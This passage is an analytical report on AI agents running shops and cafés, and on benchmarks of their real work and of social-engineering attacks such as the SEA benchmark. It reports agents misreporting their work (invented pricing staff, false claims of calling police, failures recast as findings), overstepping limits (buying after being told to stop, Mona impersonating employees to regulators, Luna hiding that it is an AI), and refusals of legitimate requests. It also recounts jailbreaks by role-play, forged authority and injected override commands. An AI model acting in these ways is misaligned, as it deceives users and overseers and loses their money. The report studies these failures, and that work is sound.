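By the time of the interview, newer Sonnet models had taken over both roles and divided the work in a similar way. Seymour handled new projects, while Claudius dealt with daily requests and was less likely to quote prices that were too low. They still got in each other's way. Seymour once told Claudius to leave a purchase alone, but Claudius had already started the checkout and bought the item anyway.

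### Onions, thieves and an election

As Anthropic's employees asked for fewer discounts, they found other ways to test the shop. A product engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe $60. Another employee then mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Seymour called the deal off. Few human shopkeepers would know about the Act, but most would probably question whether an office snack shop should bet on onion prices.

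Another employee claimed to have seen people taking things from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had not identified them. Though it had no authority to hire anyone, it then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The worst confusion came when Claudius held a vote on what to call the new CEO agent. According to Petersson, one man convinced it that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had said every Apple employee backed the man's suggestion. Claudius gave that name 164,000 votes. Someone else claimed, with no evidence, that their whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius accepted that too. The same person then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for an election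 and announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers the new CEO resigning the next day.

In the onion and security guard cases, the agents backed down after one remark from a colleague. That was lucky for the shop, but it doesn't show good judgement, because an agent that drops a bad plan as soon as somebody objects may drop a good one just as easily.

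### Andon Labs' other machines

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, including the one at Anthropic and another at xAI called Grokbox, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers six language models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in to help. This evidence probably overlaps with Project Vend, since the business in several of the examples is called "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose.

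In the most expensive example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour in which everything cost $1. It offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. He had paid no money and, after ordering $13 of goods, still had $48,987 to spend.

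Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent later estimated that the happy hour had brought in $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It discovered this only after someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. It then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Because the agents were suggestible, a timely question or reminder from a well-meaning customer could also get them to correct a mistake. Andon Labs says that reminding an agent of its profit goal often had this effect.

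Some customers exploited a weakness in the agent's software rather than in its judgement. The software showed the agent only each Slack user's display name. A group copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee, and the agent, which had almost no way to tell the impostors from the employee, agreed to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a human had to approve the final purchase. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which an agent tried to license new algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million to spend.

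The agents deceived their customers as well, usually to please them. When Petersson asked an agent running on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model who made sure prices were fair, it described a pricing team and then invented names for its four members. An agent running on GPT-5 kept insisting it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, even when an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying. Both agents ran on OpenAI models, which makes it less likely that the eagerness to please was unique to Claude.

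### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let people outside the company test Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which the newspaper's journalists tried the set-ups from both phases. Claudius began with $1,000. The machine had no locks or sensors, so customers paid on the honor system, and Joanna Stern, the reporter in charge of the trial, had to stock it and log its contents.

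For the first week, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 with no supervisor, and Stern had to approve its purchases. While only a few colleagues could write to it, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius eventually announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", with two hours of free goods. It was supposed to end the same day, but Rob Barry, the data journalism director, then cited a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and everything became free.

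Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation, a live fish and some bottles of wine, and gave them all away. A human also had to approve each purchase, but that person was Stern, who was writing an article about the experiment and had little reason to block the PlayStation. The same kind of check prevented the sale of $5 MacBooks at Andon Labs, where the person doing the checking wanted the shop to survive.

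The second set-up used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour as CEO, and allowed orders of up to $80 without approval. For a while, Claudius rejected all requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged document that described the shop as a public-benefit company with a duty to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff. She added forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's powers and halted all for-profit sales.

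Claudius recognised the minutes as a probable fraud and warned Seymour, who replied that it would accept nothing until one of four named people had confirmed the meeting. The check was sensible but flawed. Seymour described the four as board members, a status they seem to have had only in the forged minutes, and two of them, Stern and Barry, were hardly neutral witnesses. The check made no difference in the end, because Seymour accepted the board's decision after discussing it with Claudius, and everything was free again.

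The older agent seems to have accepted Barry's rule as genuine, while the newer pair spotted the forgery, named a way to check it, and then gave in. The second shop needed a rule that a suspected fraud stays rejected until someone outside the conversation has confirmed the claim, however long the agents discuss it. Better detection would not have helped, because the agents had already spotted the forgery.

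The trial probably ended with a loss of several hundred dollars, after a low point of more than $1,000. The newspaper's headline gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars", but the article says that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red. The larger figure is from the end of the first set-up, before the newspaper returned the PlayStation, which cost around $500 in shops at the time. With that money back, a loss of a little over $1,000 falls to hundreds of dollars. The second round of free goods must have added to the loss again, but the article gives no closing balance.

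Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window filled up, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of its goals and rules. This is a plausible explanation for the effect of Long's 140 messages. It explains Barry's success less well, since he seems to have needed little more than a demand, although the channel was by then full of other people's messages. Petersson's original Vending-Bench study also found no clear link between a full context window and a failed run.

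### What the agents did not check

In each of these cases, the agent could have avoided the loss or embarrassment by checking something before it acted.

| Unchecked question | Cases |
|---|---|
| Identity: is this person who they say they are? | The copied Slack profile; the message from "Tim Cook" |
| Authority: may this person, or the agent, decide this? | The compliance rule; the forged board minutes; Mihir's election; the offer to hire a guard |
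| Facts: is the claim true, and what does the item cost? | The earlier promise of a discount; made-up discount codes; the uncounted votes; the tungsten cubes; the $1 Cybertruck |
| Law: is this legal? | The onion contract; the $10 wage |

Some cases belong in more than one row. Mihir's election, for example, began with a false vote count and ended with a false transfer of power.

Identity is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the software around the model can handle it. If that software shows the agent a unique account number next to each name, a copied profile no longer works. The software can also supply many of the other facts the agent needs to check. Once Claudius could see what it had paid for its stock, it had less reason to sell at a loss, and a record of past orders would show whether it had promised someone a discount.

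Authority is harder to check than identity. Barry was who he said he was and did hold a senior position at the newspaper, so he would have passed an identity check. Claudius needed to know who was allowed to change its prices, and it needed a way to reach that person outside the chat. Legal problems are harder still to catch, because the agent has to suspect one before it looks for one. Claudius could have found the Onion Futures Act with a web search, but nothing prompted it to search.

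In phase two, Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times, and both improved. Most of the failures reported from that phase involved votes, job offers or contracts, which Claudius was not required to check. This suggests that compulsory checks work, but only for questions someone thought of in advance. The evidence is limited because Anthropic chose which stories to tell and the model improved over the same period.

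### How far to trust these trials

Unlike ordinary customers, the people who tested these shops were Anthropic employees, who know a great deal about language models, and journalists who had been invited to break the machine. They had plenty of time and risked nothing by getting caught. A typical shop would face far fewer attempts at deception. But most of the testers wanted amusement or a free snack, and a professional fraudster with thousands of dollars to gain might be more patient.

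These trials are good evidence that such tricks can work and of how they work, but they can't give an attack success rate because nobody published a count of the failed attempts. Andon Labs says that people made several attempts at each location on most days. At three a day, one machine would face about 90 in a month. The published successes amount to a dozen or two across all the machines, but these are the memorable ones, and there may have been many more.

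The agents probably looked worse than they had to because they lacked defences. Graham told The Wall Street Journal that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. But human help also made the agents look better, since without the people who reviewed purchases and emails, the agent that agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 might have bought some.

No human ran any of these shops for comparison. Companies lose money to forged invoices and people posing as executives, and a new employee might well hand out free snacks for an afternoon if a director claimed that a rule required it. It is much harder to imagine the same employee selling a Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs' view has changed with its agents. In 2025 its report said that a human would never make that mistake. By June 2026 Petersson was saying of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans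 can do much better", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. His comparison is only an informed impression from someone whose company builds the agents.

Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 are also several generations behind the best models of late 2026, and a more recent trial went better. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to make Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for the event, misbehave. Vendo refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects. It also rejected a letter that one editor had used Claude to forge on the hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

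The refusal is encouraging, and Petersson took it as a sign that people can't easily get illegal goods out of an AI. But it is a limited test of whether an agent checks claims of authority, because an agent can refuse to buy illegal goods without asking whether the letter is genuine. Even the Claudius of early 2025 turned down harmful orders during the period when it was giving away tungsten cubes. A better test would be a forged letter that asks for something harmless, such as free drinks for everyone at the conference.

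## How do agents do on real work without an attacker?

Claudius made some of its most expensive mistakes when no one was trying to trick it. For example, it sold tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. Before blaming an agent's losses on gullibility, we need to know how often it fails when the people it deals with are honest.

### A gift shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that sells games, books, candles and household goods. The company signed a three-year lease and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and $100,000. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space.

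On its own, Luna chose the stock, designed the branding and commissioned a mural. It also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and decided whom to hire, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. When it thought candidates would be put off by an AI employer, it didn't tell them it was an AI, though nobody had tricked it into hiding this.

Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. According to the post, Luna consulted a "Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy.

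One of the shop's clerks gave IEEE Spectrum a less flattering account, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, and the staff do the physical work. In photos of the floor, it repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. He sometimes ignores its requests to look for things in the stockroom, because that would leave the shop unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

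Both accounts could be true. An AI manager can make dozens of decisions a day and still depend on an employee to ignore the bad ones. If so, the shop's record makes the manager look better than it is.

The stock has been odd from the start. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and chose several books about AI. When a reporter from SFGate visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, there were no other customers. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell the reporter a can of Olipop soda. The reporter had to order it from Luna through a telephone receiver, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

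By then $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The shop had lost about $8,000 a month over five months. At that rate the money would run out in the spring of 2027, about a year into the lease. The monthly loss may have slowed since the opening, because some of the money presumably went on fitting out the shop and buying the first stock. Human owners lose money on gift shops too, so the loss is weaker evidence against Luna than Luna's particular mistakes are.

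### The forgotten policy

In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before it acted. According to SFGate, the worker had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's credit card.

Luna repeatedly warned a worker and then recommended the dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Headlines saying that an AI had fired a human therefore overstated Luna's power. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

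The decision itself seems easy to defend. Most managers would probably have acted well before the seventeenth late arrival, so Luna's failure was one of memory and initiative. Pandey also says the case shows that agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. The harness could help with both problems by showing Luna the attendance policy and the worker's record each time a worker clocks in late.

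### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. Mona applied for the permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and hired two people after phone interviews, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. A columnist who visited in June for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) thought it looked like any other coffee shop from the outside, with an ordinary menu of avocado toast, sandwiches and buns.

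Mona's stock orders were more unusual. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

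Andon Labs blames the ordering problems on Mona's limited context window. Newser reports that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona loses track of it. This explains the duplicate purchases well but the eggs less well, since Mona could have asked the staff what was in the kitchen.

In a more serious failure, Mona impersonated two of its employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The employees could have been held responsible for emails they didn't write. Claudius had been tricked by people using false identities, but nobody seems to have prompted Mona to use them.

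PYMNTS puts the café's earnings in its first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, while Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* gives sales of about $5,700. Less than $5,000 of the $21,000 budget remained, but most of the spending was on one-time setup costs. At 50 to 80 customers a day, either figure comes to between $4 and $8 per customer, about the price of a coffee and perhaps a bun.

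The café was much busier than the shop, but this doesn't mean that Gemini is a better manager than Claude. People buy coffee every day and seldom buy Chinese checkers twice, and the baristas could make good coffee whatever Mona ordered.

Andon Labs also gains publicity from both businesses. Barmann (2026) says in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose except marketing, and admits that his own reporting gives the company what it wants. Andon Market's homepage advertises its coverage in The New York Times. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a product that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents.

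Publicity brings in curious visitors who wouldn't come to an ordinary café, so the sales figures probably overstate how well the agents perform. Funny mistakes, such as the exploding eggs, also get more coverage than routine tasks done correctly, such as ordering milk. The mistakes are believable because Andon Labs' staff and outside reporters describe similar ones, but we don't have a failure rate for either business.

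### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real commissions in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields. They took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 a project.

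An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how agents fall short. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Claude Fable 5's version was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. Another project called for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, not from its 3D model, which was malformed and had no surface textures. A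 client who looked only at the picture could have paid for the work without noticing these flaws.

The best score has risen quickly:

| Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
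| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5 in July, a difference of less than one project.

For the July results, the index's makers ran Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and Scale's evaluators judged the work by hand. The agents had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and each project could take up to 24 hours and cost up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. At $150 a project and a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950 in model fees, well above the average professional's $580. The real cost was lower because many projects didn't reach the limit, but a client would also have had to pay somebody to find the roughly one in six deliveries that were acceptable.

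A second agent reviewed each delivery as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. The reviewer opened the files itself and checked them against the brief, whereas Seymour mostly heard about customers from Claudius.

The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that refers readers to the model's system card for details of the method and doesn't identify who graded the projects. The choice of grader can greatly affect scores on this benchmark. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge had matched the human average on the older models used to calibrate it, but it couldn't reliably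 operate the professional software well enough to spot flaws like the missing bathroom.

If a judge that generous had graded Fable 5.2, its true score would be between 14% and 18%. There is no sign that this happened. Even if it did, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be more reliable than the 41.3% itself, because the automated judge ranked models in nearly the right order. Developer-reported scores generally deserve some caution, and this one would be more convincing if Scale's evaluators had confirmed it.

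Even a perfect score would not mean that agents could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Luna had no brief, so it had to decide what a gift shop should sell, and it had to remember in August what it had written months before. The length of the work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least on the index, where agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. They could finish some coding and digital art in minutes, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

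### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in the October results with 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

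The agents tended to do the easier parts of a task and miss the harder ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled an employer who trusted the report.

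*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of another round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two were about level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

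In October the index predicted the leaders' performance on Epoch's tasks well. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and the two tied on the tasks. They had different strengths even then, since Astra was behind Fable 5.1 on the software engineering part of the index. A buyer who relied on the index in November would have missed a 17-point difference.

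*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it reports that the model was weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2 is therefore not necessarily better at real work in general. An employer would learn more from trying both models on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

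No model met the standard on any task, but this result understates what models can do because Epoch had already removed a task that a model could do. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch took chart-making out of the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models could take over much of its work and still fail every task left in the test.

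An agent can also have a high average score but finish very few tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It meets all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10). If the chance of meeting each requirement is 65%, that falls to about 1%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a similar pattern on a benchmark of 91 office tasks, where Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several documents. Such errors take more work to catch than a missing file, because somebody has to read the documents again.

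### The same task three times

All of these scores are averages, and an employer also needs to know whether an agent that does a job well once will do it well again. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 63 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once.

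We can work out roughly how consistent it was from those two numbers. The one task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two were either on one task or on two different tasks, so it solved 19 or 18 of the 21 tasks every time. Its pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed, was therefore 90% or 86%. If every task had been equally difficult, a 92% success rate would have given a pass^3 of only 78%.

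So Fable 5.1 was fairly predictable on these tasks. An employer could use a few trial runs to find the task it always fails and give that task to a person. But three attempts at each of 21 tasks is a small sample, and the median run took only 5.4 minutes.

An agent's results can vary more from run to run on longer tasks. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's results in three runs at the simulated company NovaMind ranged from bankruptcy to a fortune.

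### How fast the gap is closing

On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The change is smaller for a client, because the share of projects that fail fell from 97.5% to about 59%. Part of the rise up to July came from a better harness and bigger budgets, which the index's makers introduced along with the newer models.

The latest jump looks too large to be luck. With 240 projects, the standard error of a score near 40% is about three percentage points, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. But Fable 5.1 had scored two points higher than Fable 5, and with gains this uneven, it would be rash to extrapolate to a date when agents will reach 100%.

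Progress on Epoch's tasks was just as uneven. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed all his tasks. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. A model already makes some of Epoch's charts.

Nobody has measured a trend for the shops. Many of their failures look fixable with existing software, since a list of past orders and kitchen equipment would have prevented much of what ended up in the Hall of Shame. It is less clear how a list would have helped Luna stock products people in Cow Hollow wanted.

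A large part of the gap between test scores and performance on real work therefore has nothing to do with deception. Even by Anthropic's figure, the best agent fails nearly six in ten freelance projects for clients who want it to succeed. The failure rate is falling fast, but that progress may not make agents harder to fool. The index's clients supply honest briefs, and Epoch's staff had no reason to forge documents, so an agent could score 100% on both tests and still give away its stock if someone showed it fake board minutes.

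## How often does social engineering work on agents in tests?

The attempts to trick Claudius gave no attack success rate, which requires testers to make the same set of attempts on every agent and record the failures too. He et al. did this for 11 models with SEA, their social engineering benchmark. Depending on the model, the attacker succeeded in 16.9% to 84.3% of the tasks in Chinese and 38.8% to 94.4% in English.

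### Inside the SEA benchmark

The agent plays the personal assistant of a fictional user. It can read the user's records, phone the user's contacts, search the web, look up passwords and send money through simulated versions of apps such as WeChat and PayPal. The tasks cover eight areas: payments, shopping, social life, work, travel, investments, smart-home devices and the agent's own expense account. Each area has five scenarios at four levels of difficulty in two languages, which makes 320 tasks. The researchers based the tasks on real fraud cases, consulted anti-fraud specialists and spent about an hour on each task.

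GPT-5.4 plays the attacker. It gets a person to impersonate, some facts about the user and a list of things to ask for, and it improvises the conversation until it succeeds or meets five refusals in a row. The levels differ in what the attacker knows and in what happens if the agent tries to check the story:

| Level | What the attacker knows | What the agent finds if it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Real contacts and records contradict the story |
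| 2 | Basic facts about the user's family | Real contacts and records contradict the story |
| 3 | Private records, such as medical history and past payments | Nobody answers, and searches turn up nothing |
| 4 | The same private records | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information. By that measure a loss of 50 yuan counts the same as a loss of 40,000, so the researchers also record how much the agent lost. The other three measures are the share of suspicious claims the agent checked, how many turns it took to recognise the attack, and how often it reported doing something it hadn't done.

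| Model | Attack success, Chinese | Attack success, English | Claims checked, Chinese | False reports of action, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 16.9% | – | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 35.0% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 14.2% | 212 |
| Gemini 3.1 (Google) | 52.5% | 38.8% | 11.5% | 287 |
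| MiniMax 2.7 (MiniMax) | 58.1% | 39.4% | 15.1% | 216 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | 61.8% | 53.7% | 15.3% | 187 |
| DeepSeek-v4 (DeepSeek) | 75.0% | 72.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (Alibaba) | 75.6% | 75.0% | 6.7% | 191 |
| Seed 2.0 (ByteDance) | 79.4% | 94.4% | 13.8% | 227 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 84.3% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 120 |

Each attack success rate comes from 160 tasks, and GPT-6 leads GPT-5.4 by only two tasks, which is too close to rank them. The four best English results are also too close to rank, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

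He and colleagues conclude from the differences between the two columns that a model's resistance depends on the language. This may be true, but the English tasks have different scenarios, apps and characters from the Chinese ones, so GPT-5.4 may have done worse in English because the English attacks were better. Attacks set in the workplace, for example, succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

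### Agents rarely check

On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models checked an average of about 14.5% of the claims that needed checking. Even the standard prompt required every agent to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel before acting.

Models that checked more claims were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most but lost to the attacker in 75% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 checked less than a third as many and lost in 18.1%. He et al. suggest that GPT-6, which also checked few claims, resists attacks because it is generally cautious.

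Attacks succeeded far more often at level 3, where the agent can no longer reach anyone who would contradict the attacker's story, than at level 2. The researchers take this as confirmation that being able to check is the main defence. That is a natural interpretation, but it's hard to reconcile with how little the agents checked when they could.

Level 3 also gives the attacker private records to make the story convincing, and five to eight things to ask for instead of the one to three in level 2. The extra requests alone could produce a jump. If an agent gives in to any single request 15% of the time, the attacker succeeds in 28% of conversations with two requests and 56% of those with five. To measure how much checking helps on its own, someone would have to run the level 3 attacks with working phone lines.

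Checking a story can also make things worse when accomplices answer the phone. In one level 4 conversation, DeepSeek-v4 tried all five ways of confirming the story, got false confirmation, and sent $6,550 in six payments.

### False reports of protective action

Agents under attack often reported actions they hadn't taken, such as calling the police or sending money. Opus 4.6 did this 195 times in 160 Chinese tasks. He et al. conclude that much of its apparent safety comes from these false reports rather than from real defence.

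Counting false reports can't establish that they made attacks fail. A false report could stop an attack, because a fraudster who hears that the money is on its way may stop asking for it. But if an agent refuses to pay and also falsely claims to have called the police, it was the refusal that protected the money. GPT-6 and GPT-5.4 made the fewest false reports and lost least often, while Gemini 3.1 made the most and lost in more than half its tasks. The researchers could test for this effect by having the software notify the attacker after each false report that nothing had happened, and seeing whether the attacker then succeeded more often.

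The researchers' results give little support to their further argument that an agent that makes many false reports must be just as unreliable in ordinary work. Opus 4.6 made three false reports in 40 legitimate Chinese tasks, compared with more than one per task under attack, though the conversations under attack were probably much longer. The false reports are still dangerous to the user, who won't call the police if the agent says it already has.

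### Extra rules, extra training and refusals

He and colleagues tested a safety prompt that added five rules to the agent's instructions, such as confirming who is asking before any transfer and never entering passwords on an outside page. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to resist attacks. GPT-5.4 generated the training attacks, starting from 48 tasks, and revised them based on what worked. The training rewarded the agent for checking claims and penalised it for dangerous actions. About two-fifths of the practice conversations contained legitimate requests, so that the agent wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

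The researchers also gave most of the models legitimate requests to measure unnecessary refusals. The requests came from real contacts, had a calm tone, and a check would have confirmed them. The table shows the Chinese-language results, including those for a version of the attacks with injected commands.

| Agent | Attack success | Attack success with injected commands | Legitimate requests completed | Legitimate requests refused |
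|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 87.5% | 5.0% |

With the safety prompt, GPT-5.4 lost to the attacker in only one of 160 tasks, but the prompt also raised its refusals of legitimate requests from 45% to 55%. Suppose a user's agent gets 1,000 requests for money or information, and ten of them are scams as good as SEA's. GPT-5.4 with the safety prompt would stop nearly every scam but refuse about 545 legitimate requests. The trained Qwen3-8B would fall for about four scams and refuse about 50 legitimate requests. Most users would probably give up on the GPT-5.4 agent within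 a week, unless a single scam could ruin them.

GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate on the standard Chinese tasks, but it was not tested on legitimate requests, so its resistance may come from good judgement or from refusing nearly everyone.

The most encouraging result comes from the trained model, which completed 77.5% of the legitimate Chinese requests after checking them, up from 12.5% before training. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. Attacks succeeded against it about as often as against Opus 4.6, a much larger model, but still more than twice as often as against GPT-6. The training excluded the benchmark's own tasks, but GPT-5.4 ran the attacks in both the training and the test, so the model may partly have learned to recognise GPT-5.4's style of attack. A test with another attacker would show how much of the improvement carries over.

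Adding safety rules to the prompt had mixed effects on false reports. GLM-5's rose from 187 to 221, but its false reports in English only went from 130 to 131, and GPT-5.4's fell in both languages. GLM-5 also checked twice as many claims with the rules as without them. He and colleagues also warn, based on the rise from 187 to 221, that safety prompts teach agents to talk about safety instead of practising it, but this reads too much into one number.

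### When the scam contains a command

In the version with injected commands, the attacker's story also included orders to the agent, such as to ignore its safety rules. The share of Chinese tasks in which GPT-5.4 lost rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while the share for Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. The English results moved in the same directions.

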